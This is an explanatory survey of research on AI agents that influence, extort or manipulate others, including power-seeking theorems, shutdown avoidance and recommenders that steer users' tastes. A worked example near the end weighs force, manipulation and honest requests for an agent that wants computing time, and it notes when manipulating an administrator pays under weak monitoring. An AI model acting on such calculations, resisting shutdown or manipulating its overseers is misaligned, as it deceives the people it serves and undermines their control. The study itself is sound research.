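The agents played two games in which they earned reward by collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where agents have picked too many. In the short run, each agent does best by leaving the cleaning to others or picking as many apples as it can, but the group does best if agents clean the river and limit their picking. Jaques and colleagues added the influence reward to the reward for apples, and groups with influencers collected more apples in both games than groups of standard learners, which hardly learned in Harvest. These results come from the best settings the researchers tried, with five random seeds each, so they show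 what the reward can achieve after tuning but not how reliably it works.

In one high-scoring Cleanup run, a single influencer learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. A neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's field of view. The influencer earned its reward because the neighbour changed course, and the neighbour gained a useful signal.

In a further experiment, every agent could send symbols to the others. The experimenters rewarded the choice of symbols for influence, but rewarded movement only for apples. In Cleanup, the best setting used no apple reward for the symbols. Agents that were influenced more often also tended to collect more apples. Over 100 runs with different settings, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was rare, exceeding its average level in fewer than one time step in ten.

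Jaques and colleagues attribute the cooperation to the listener's freedom to ignore the speaker. A listener that learns only from its own apples will come to act on a symbol only if doing so tends to bring it apples, so it learns to ignore a speaker that sends false signals. They add that this depends on repeated dealings, since a speaker that meets a listener only once has no future influence over it to lose. The listener's freedom also doesn't rule out threats. A listener that will lose apples unless it obeys does better by obeying, so a threat is useful information to it, but only because the speaker will carry it out. The agents in this experiment had no special reason to carry out threats, because their movements earned no reward for influence.

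When the reward covers physical actions, the listener's freedom protects it less. An agent that sometimes blocks a doorway and sometimes leaves it open strongly influences everyone who needs to pass. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another non-cooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the task and the weight given to influence.

In the last experiment, each agent learned to predict the others by watching their actions, and used those predictions to compute its own influence. The groups still did better than standard learners. An influence reward therefore doesn't require access to another agent's inner workings, so in principle a designer could reward an agent for influencing people.

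### Companions and villains in a video game

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster wrote, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes the maxim as a motivation for empowerment. The maxim doesn't specify whose choices. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), made that a setting that a game designer can adjust. An NPC, or non-player character, is a figure in a video game that the computer controls. Theirs chooses the action with the highest expected value of

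$$\alpha_{O}\,\mathcal{E}_{O} + \alpha_{P}\,\mathcal{E}_{P} + \alpha_{T}\,\mathcal{E}_{T}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{O}$ is the character's own empowerment, $\mathcal{E}_{P}$ is the player's, and $\mathcal{E}_{T}$ is transfer empowerment, here the character's potential influence on what the player will perceive. The weights $\alpha$ set how much each counts. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, kept the formula and changed the sign of the player's weight.

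| | Own empowerment | Player's empowerment | Influence on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion (2016) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Adversary (2018) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Both characters were in a simple dungeon game with rooms, corridors and weapons. The companion shot enemies that threatened the player, followed the player down corridors and kept out of the way. When enemies threatened them both and the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. Nobody had programmed these behaviours individually. They arose because the companion's objective gave weight to the player's empowerment, which falls when the player is blocked and is zero when the player is dead. The companion had no reason to protect the player when that weight was set to zero.

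The companion at first tended to keep out of the player's line of fire, because its calculation treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. To make it behave like a friend, Guckelsberger and colleagues added what they call a trust function, which removes from the calculation any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. An agent that values its own control and has no information about other people's intentions will treat them as hazards, even if it also values their control.

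The adversary's behaviour depended on its abilities. On a platform surrounded by lava, an adversary with the ability to push forced the player into the lava and blocked every way back. When the experimenters also let it heal the player, it still pushed the player in, but it began healing when the player was close to death. This kept the player alive in the lava with too little health to reach the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that the adversary can still control a living player, and that a player with almost no health has almost no control itself. When they reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

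Those observations come from a handful of scenes that the researchers designed and interpreted themselves. A master's thesis, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, later tested the idea in 39,240 games on 120 maps, with a program in the player's role. The player scored lower with a character in the hostile setting than with one that acted at random. The supportive setting did not produce supportive behaviour, possibly because removing almost any option hurts a player, whereas adding one helps only if the player has a use for it.

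### Extortion in a repeated game

An agent can also control the payoffs of another agent's choices. In game theory, exploitation normally depends on an opponent's errors, but extortion works even on an opponent who makes none.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect score less than two who always cooperate. When the game repeats indefinitely, players can reward or punish each other for earlier moves. A player using the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

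In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found that one player can force an unfair division of the payoffs. The player picks an extortion factor and follows a rule that depends only on the previous round. With a factor of 3, the extorter's long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

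For a factor of 3, the rule consists of the four probabilities (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0):

| What happened last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from the extorter's last move | Extorter's gain over 1, minus 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
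| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column treats cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extorter's chance of cooperating goes from 1 to 11/13, a fall of 4/26. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, since otherwise the extorter's rate of cooperation would rise or fall forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column must average zero too. If $s_X$ is the extorter's average score and $s_Y$ is the opponent's, then

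$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants, which is why game theorists call these "zero-determinant" strategies.

The actual scores against an opponent who always cooperates follow from how often each outcome occurs. Only two outcomes are possible: both cooperate, or only the opponent does. Let $f$ be the long-run fraction of rounds in which both cooperate. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after such a round and 7/26 after any other, so

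$$f = \tfrac{11}{13}f + \tfrac{7}{26}(1-f), \qquad f = \tfrac{7}{11}$$

The extorter therefore averages $3 \cdot \tfrac{7}{11} + 5 \cdot \tfrac{4}{11} = \tfrac{41}{11}$, or about 3.73, and the opponent averages $3 \cdot \tfrac{7}{11} = \tfrac{21}{11}$, or about 1.91. An opponent who tosses a coin each round averages 1.52, and the extorter then averages 2.56. If the opponent always defects, both players average 1.

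Full cooperation is the opponent's best reply to this rule, even though most of the benefit goes to the extorter. Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with a factor of 5 playing against opponents that adjusted their play in small steps to raise their own scores. In all ten runs that they plot, the extorter ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 points, against 1.59 for the opponent. There is a limit to how much the extorter can demand, because as the factor grows, the opponent's best score falls towards 1 and its reason to cooperate disappears.

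A related rule lets a player fix the opponent's score. If the player cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the same four outcomes, the opponent averages exactly 2 points in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson point out that a player who can set the opponent's score can also vary it over time, and so reward any habit the player wants the opponent to learn.

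*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) describes these strategies as allowing "the manipulation and extortion of opponents". The word "manipulation" fits loosely at best, because the extorter can publish its four probabilities in advance and cooperating will still be the opponent's best reply. Extortion is closer to exploitation in the moral sense, like selling water to the lost hiker. With an extortion factor of 3, the opponent gets a quarter of the two players' combined gain over mutual defection.

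### When extortion fails

Extorters do badly against each other. If both enforce a factor of 3, each one's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Two extorters therefore score 1 each, while two cooperators score 3 each.

This limits how far extortion can spread in a population where successful strategies multiply. Suppose the population contains only extorters with a factor of 3 and players who always cooperate, and they meet at random. A rare extorter earns 3.73 while cooperators earn 3. But once extorters are common, they mostly meet each other, and cooperators do better. The two types earn the same when extorters make up 4/9 of the population. Among tit-for-tat players, extorters can't spread even when they are rare. Tit-for-tat gives both sides equal long-run scores, and the extortion rule allows equal scores only when both sides earn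 1, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other. Extorters could avoid some of these losses by recognising other extorters and not extorting them, but other strategies would then evolve to counter the recognition.

A human opponent can also refuse to be extorted. If someone switches from full cooperation to defection, they lose 0.91 points a round and the extorter loses 2.73. If the extorter gives in and plays fairly, the refuser gets 3 points a round instead of 1.91, so about eight rounds of fair play make up for ten rounds of refusal. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. But refusal makes sense only if the extorter might change course. If the extorter has set the rule running and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the refuser loses points and gains nothing.

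Software may be better placed to extort people than another person would be. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. Extortion earned the programs more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, so telling them this did not protect them from extortion. More than half of the extorting programs finished with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have seen less point in punishing a machine, or felt less insulted by its demands.

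An extorter that keeps learning is easier to resist. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies, which make fairness more profitable than extortion for an extorter that can adapt. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) finds that this defence is weaker when agents gain extra from being more competitive. A firm would create that condition if it gave its negotiating software extra reward for beating the other side.

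### Shaping what another agent learns

An extorter can keep its rule fixed and wait for the opponent to adapt. In opponent shaping, an agent more actively influences its opponent by choosing actions for their effect on what another learning agent will learn. An early method, LOLA (2018), includes a prediction of the opponent's next learning step in the agent's own training. When two LOLA agents trained against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned to play tit-for-tat. LOLA relies on the assumption that the agent knows how its opponent learns. In later methods, the agent instead learns from experience how opponents change.

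Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the idea to large language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The models played simple two-choice games by producing one token each round, such as "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect. An ordinary learner received the result of the last round, and training updated it after every episode of 20 rounds to increase its score. The shaper received a running count of all the outcomes so far, and training updated it only after five episodes in a row, to increase its total score over all five. A move that lost the shaper points at first could therefore raise its total if it led the opponent to learn something the shaper could use later.

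After training, each pair played 100 games. In this experiment's prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses one if they differ. In chicken, two players drive at each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 3. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if neither does, each loses 5.

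| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper did better than any extortion strategy could. With these payoffs, an extorter would get less than 3.67 points against a full cooperator, however large its extortion factor, and the opponent would still get at least 1. The shaper's opponent got 0.10, though it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. This is exploitation in the full game-theoretic sense, because the shaper profited from an error its opponent had learned to make. The shaper began training with a high rate of cooperation and reduced it sharply. It then held the rate steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, before letting it drift down. Against opponents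 that were initially little inclined to cooperate, it kept cooperating for longer before exploiting them.

The shaper's extra information does not explain these results. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes within each episode, and it still ended up in mutual defection. In chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to gain an advantage, but this reversed when the experimenters relabelled the opponent's moves, which changed the opponent's starting habits. The shaper won whichever habits the opponent started with.

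The same training could also help both players. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer: a player who does so gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Two ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each, but when one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters gave the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The players then cooperated instead of both defecting, and the shaper got 5.88 and the opponent 2.86. As with the game characters, the agent's objective determined whether its influence helped or hurt the other agent.

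Garcia Segura and colleagues considered making the shaper benevolent by rewarding it with the sum of both players' scores, but that moved the game's equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. The shaper has little reason to defect in return, because its reward is higher when it scores 0 and the opponent scores 4 than when both defect.

The experiments used only one small model, in two-choice games without conversation. The experimenters tuned the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent but kept the ordinary learners' settings mostly fixed. The final scores do not show whether an opponent would have learned to defect if it had trained for longer. The method also depends on an opponent that keeps learning from its interactions with the shaper. A deployed language model with fixed weights would not learn in this way, though it could still adapt within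 a conversation.

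## Do agents with other goals seek control too?

Few designers build AI systems to maximise empowerment. They usually set another goal, such as answering questions, delivering parcels or finding a mathematical proof. An agent with such a goal gets no reward for control itself, but control may still help it succeed.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. A robot whose final goal is to deliver parcels and one whose final goal is to water plants both have the instrumental goal of keeping their batteries charged. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will have many instrumental goals in common.

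In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most widely quoted version in 2012, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from it. Bostrom claims that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro predicts behaviour directly, whereas Bostrom infers what agents will do from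 what would be useful to them, an inference that critics have since attacked.

### From useful power to power over people

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats Bostrom's examples as ways of gaining power, which he describes roughly as having more options. He then builds an argument with six premises, each about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems will make plans, and they will understand what gaining power would do for them.
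2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that have a high impact, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
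6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six hold at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls these estimates subjective and unstable.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith illustrates its role with a system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to plan the supply better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include misleading people about the system's goals, manipulating attempts to monitor it, making people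 more reliant on it and manipulating politics. On this argument, an agent could come to manipulate people even if none of its goals concern them.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the theorems that he and his co-authors first published in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They work with an agent in a world that has finitely many states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most reward over time. Turner's measure of power, which he writes as POWER, is how well an agent could do from its present state, averaged over many reward functions:

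$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the present state and $R$ is a reward function. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. $V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Turner subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change its present state. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

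Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one room, and the right branch leads to a hall with doors to three rooms. The robot stays forever in whichever room it enters, both routes take equally long, and only the rooms give reward. Each room's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A robot that has gone left must accept its room's reward, which averages 0.5. A robot in the hall can choose the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such rewards averages 0.75. These averages are the robot's POWER in each position.

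The optimal policy goes to the room with the highest reward. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be that room, and three of them are on the right, so the optimal policy goes right three times in four. The fraction is the same for any distribution, not just the uniform one, if all the rewards are drawn independently from it and ties have probability zero, because each room is still equally likely to have the highest reward. If the hall had 99 rooms, the optimal policy would go right 99 times in 100.

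### The symmetry argument

Turner's theorems do not require rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose room A is on the left and rooms B, C and D are on the right. If a reward function makes A the best room, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D makes that room the best instead. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has three rearranged versions that favour the right, and no two left-favouring functions share a version. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, 6 with the highest reward on the left and 18 with it on the right.

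The set of all rearrangements is called an orbit, and Turner compares the proof to a vote among its members. The general theorem requires one branch to contain a copy of the other's options, up to a relabelling of the states. The branch with more options then gets at least as many votes as the other, whatever distribution of reward functions the researcher starts with.

The best-known application is to shutdown. Turner models a switched-off agent as stuck in a single state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one final screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands. For most reward functions over final screens, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by staying alive. Most of those reward functions are very different from the game's actual score.

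The theorems do not show that gaining POWER is always the best choice. Turner gives an example in which it is the worse choice for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over reward functions, so large gains for a few can raise it even if most would do better elsewhere.

He also goes beyond what he proves, with an argument he labels informal. An agent with $1 million and two years should be able to reach far more final states than one with $1,000 and two months. He therefore speculates that optimal agents tend to seek nearly all resources, and that this would bring them into conflict with people.

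### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that sends the robot left can be rearranged into three different settings that send it right, and no two left settings share any of these, then at least three times as many settings send it right as left.

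The condition covers some odd agents. A robot that seeks the room with the lowest reward goes right under 18 of the 24 arrangements, just as an optimal one does. A robot that picks a room at random goes right three-quarters of the time under every arrangement. The result excludes only agents like a robot that always goes left, whatever its settings. This breadth shows how little the theorem assumes, but it also makes the word "seek" less apt, because we wouldn't normally say that a robot choosing at random seeks power.

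Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for learning agents because rewards are rare. An agent rewarded for staying at the start will learn to stay there. If the designers move that reward to the end of the game, a stronger training method will produce an agent that gets there, but a weak one will not, so the weak method is not retargetable in this respect. Turner and Tadepalli expect that as training methods improve, they will become more retargetable and the tendency of agents to leave the first room will become stronger.

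### What the theorems leave unproved

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results fall well short of the fourth and fifth steps in Carlsmith's argument. He separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To support the third claim, a theorem would have to show that an agent has no competing values strong enough to stop it.

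He also objects that the results about shutdown support a different premise. They might explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. POWER does not explain this either, because it only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, so an agent that wants to save whales has reason to seek POWER too.

Another objection is to the counting itself. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In the fork, the room on the left might become nine rooms, in each of which the robot counts different sheep. With independent rewards, the best room is now on the left nine times in twelve. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could keep most agents harmless by adding enough of these rooms. Defenders could reply that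 a sophisticated agent would see all nine rooms as much the same. But then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

This objection weakens predictions that rest on counting states, but it does not affect the older argument about particular goals. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels has reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, since it will deliver no parcels in either.

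Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an actual agent will behave by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the road far more than robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Listing more crimes he might commit adds many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

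### Do trained goals resemble random draws?

The same problem arises for AI systems, because people choose how to train them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, and so show at most that designers need to exercise some judgement. Turner partly agrees, saying that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under his conditions, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner and Tadepalli add that training an agent with a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward, so even a well-understood reward function may be a poor guide to the agent's goals.

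Experiments have produced agents with goals that nobody intended. In one that Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such failures are better evidence about simple agents than about broadly trained systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

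That answer shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do when it could act. Turner notes more generally that an AI system may know what people want and still act on a different objective. Experiments with language-model agents test their behaviour more directly.

The comparison with random draws may also underestimate how inclined trained agents are to seek power. Carlsmith notes that an agent might come to value power for its own sake because power was correlated with good performance in training. The agent that hoarded keys is a small example, since it had come to value something useful only as a means. Training could therefore make an agent less inclined to seek power than a random draw, if designers successfully punish power-seeking, or more inclined, if power often helped the agent earn reward.

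### When power is worth its cost

Most people do not spend their lives pursuing power, though more of it would help them with many of their goals. Carlsmith attributes this to their circumstances. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few find it worthwhile to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company. He argues that people seek power when getting it takes little effort or sacrifice, and that a highly capable AI system might be in that position more often.

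The fork shows how much the price matters. Suppose going right costs the robot a fee of $c$, on the same scale as the rewards. The chance that the best room on the right is still worth more than the room on the left is

$$\tfrac34 - c + \tfrac14 c^4$$

With no fee, the robot prefers the wider choice 75% of the time. A fee of 0.25 lowers this to about 50%, and a fee of 0.5 to about 27%. Modest aims have a similar effect. If the robot is content with any room worth at least 0.1, the room on the left will satisfy it nine times in ten, and it then has no reason to pay a fee for a wider choice.

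Tarsney tries to find out exactly when the thesis holds. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Its values are random in a limited sense. No outcome starts with an advantage, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. The agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. Whether it chooses the more powerful of two positions depends on what "more" means:

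| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other position offers, and others besides | More likely than not |
| Every lottery that the other position offers, with room to shift the odds further in every direction | Almost certain |
| Every lottery that the other position offers after a relabelling of the outcomes, and others besides | At least as likely as not |
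| Every relabelled lottery, with room to shift the odds further in every direction | More likely than not |

These results cover some of Bostrom's examples. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it can get the same lottery over outcomes as if it had been destroyed, and it has other options too. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Money or computing power may make almost anything the agent wants more likely, though Tarsney says this is heavily idealised.

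Most real choices close some options and open others, and the definitions often cannot rank such choices. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome will rule that outcome out, because this guarantees it a good result instead of giving it one five times in six. An agent that values only one outcome will raise that outcome's probability, because this makes it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random values is more likely to choose.

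The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would find this attractive, unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides were very large. If AI systems share the world with many others of comparable strength, seeking power may be risky and prevent them from getting other things they value, so the thesis predicts little about their behaviour.

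Tarsney does not think that the gaps in the theory make the danger negligible. He argues that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Carlsmith replies to the critics that a system could in principle plan towards a harmful objective without ever considering seeking power, but it would have to understand how useful power was and consistently leave it out of its plans. He thinks training might achieve this, though he calls it "a delicate dance". He also says this is one of the parts of his argument where abstract reasoning is most likely to mislead.

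### From keeping options open to dominating people

None of this shows that an agent would take control away from anyone. The agent at the fork gains options when it goes right, and nobody loses any. An agent disempowers a person only if its policy leaves them with less control than they would have had under some other policy. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that researchers did not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower people. He listed the question as future work and said he had supervised some early research on it.

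Tarsney still described this as an open question in June 2025. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. Power becomes partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney finds it plausible that agents would then try to disempower each other, but he doesn't prove it. Thorstad, writing a year later, also thinks the step from preserving options to disempowering humanity needs further argument.

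Agents have learned to disempower opponents in at least one experiment. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. As Carlsmith describes it, the hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get into the hiders' room, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it away before the seekers could reach it. The ramp had no obvious use for the hiders except to keep it from the other team. But each team could succeed only if the other failed, so the experiment shows what agents may learn in such a contest without showing how common these contests will be.

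In an earlier theoretical model from 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deal with resources more directly. They imagine a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them to get the highest total value by its own standards. As Thorstad explains, the agent is willing to drain a region it does not care about, and prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. Anyone living in that region would be worse off, even though the agent had nothing against them. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent places no value on the region, which a theorem about keeping options open cannot establish.

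Controlling people can even reduce an agent's options. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, argues that disempowering humanity might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. Similarly, the robot gained access to a workshop only because a receptionist chose to open it.

An off switch is a more likely source of conflict, because someone who holds one can remove all of an agent's options at once. This gives the agent a reason to influence whether that person presses it, but not how they vote or spend their savings. The agent would have a reason to control more of the person's life only if other things they did could also stop it, or if controlling them brought it something else it needed.

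### Force, manipulation and cooperation

An agent that needs something from a person could take it by force, obtain it by manipulation or ask for it honestly. Suppose a software agent has only an email account and needs more computing time, which an administrator can grant. To use force, it would have to break into the system or make a credible threat, and either would probably alert someone who could shut it down. To manipulate the administrator, it needs only messages, which it can already send, and the administrator then supplies the access and does the work. An honest request also needs only messages, but the agent may have to offer something in return.

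Let the computing time be worth 10 to the agent, and let being shut down cost it 50. The other numbers are invented too:

| Method | Chance of success | Cost of trying | Chance of shutdown | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 30% | 5 | 90% | 3 − 5 − 45 = −47 |
| Manipulation | 80% | 1 | 4% | 8 − 1 − 2 = 5 |
| Cooperation | 90% | 2 | 0% | 9 − 2 = 7 |

Cooperation does best here because the administrator is likely to agree and the agent has nothing to hide. If the chance of agreement fell below 70%, manipulation would do better. If closer monitoring raised the chance of shutdown after a manipulative message from 4% to 14%, the expected gain from manipulation would fall to zero. Repeated dealings also favour cooperation, because an agent that took a 4% risk of shutdown with each message would more likely than not be shut down by the twentieth.

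If a more powerful agent could not be shut down by anyone, using force would have far fewer drawbacks for it, and it might need little that people could offer in exchange. Manipulation is therefore most attractive to an agent that is too weak to use force, can influence people without their noticing, and would probably be refused if it asked for what it wanted.

People are most likely to refuse when they understand the agent's goal and object to it. Thorstad observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by announcing its plans. The same holds for less dramatic conflicts. A sales agent that earns more from an unsuitable product can't rely on an honest description to sell it, even if honesty would otherwise be easy.

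## How can a misaligned goal make manipulating people pay?

The helpline program that was rewarded for callers' ratings had an influence incentive, because changing what callers thought could raise its reward. A reward based on clicks can create the same incentive, even though neither reward explicitly includes influence.

### A recommender that earns points for clicks

Suppose a news app has a recommender, a program that chooses which articles each reader sees, and the recommender gets one point for every click. One reader likes long reports about her town. If the recommender shows her those, she clicks 0.5 times a day on average. If it shows her angry stories about national politics instead, she doesn't care for them at first and clicks only 0.3 times a day. After ten days, the stories have made her angry enough to want more, and from then on she clicks 0.8 times a day.

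| | First 10 days | Next 20 days | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present taste | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Steer her towards anger | 3 | 16 | 19 |

Steering the user loses the recommender 2 clicks over the first ten days and then gains it 0.3 clicks a day, so it makes up the loss by about day 17. A recommender that plans 30 days ahead will therefore steer her, but one that plans a single day ahead never will, because steering would get it 0.3 clicks that day instead of 0.5.

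On the first day the reader would have rejected this plan, because by her original values the angry stories are a waste of time and coming to crave them would be worse. The recommender's total counts only clicks, so it leaves those values out. By day 30 she may sincerely say that she likes the feed. She can't easily discover that the recommender chose the stories for their effect on her, so this would probably count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. The recommender can do all this without any concept of anger or politics, by finding through trial and error that some sequences of articles lead to more clicks.

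Recommenders could also gain by shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that preferences differ in this way. A service may have more content for some preferences, or people with strong preferences may click more than people with mild ones.

### Tracing the path through the person

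Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The news app's diagram contains these two routes:

$$\text{articles} \rightarrow \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{articles} \rightarrow \text{reader's tastes} \rightarrow \text{clicks}$$

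The recommender uses the direct route when it shows the reader something she already likes. The other route runs through the reader herself.

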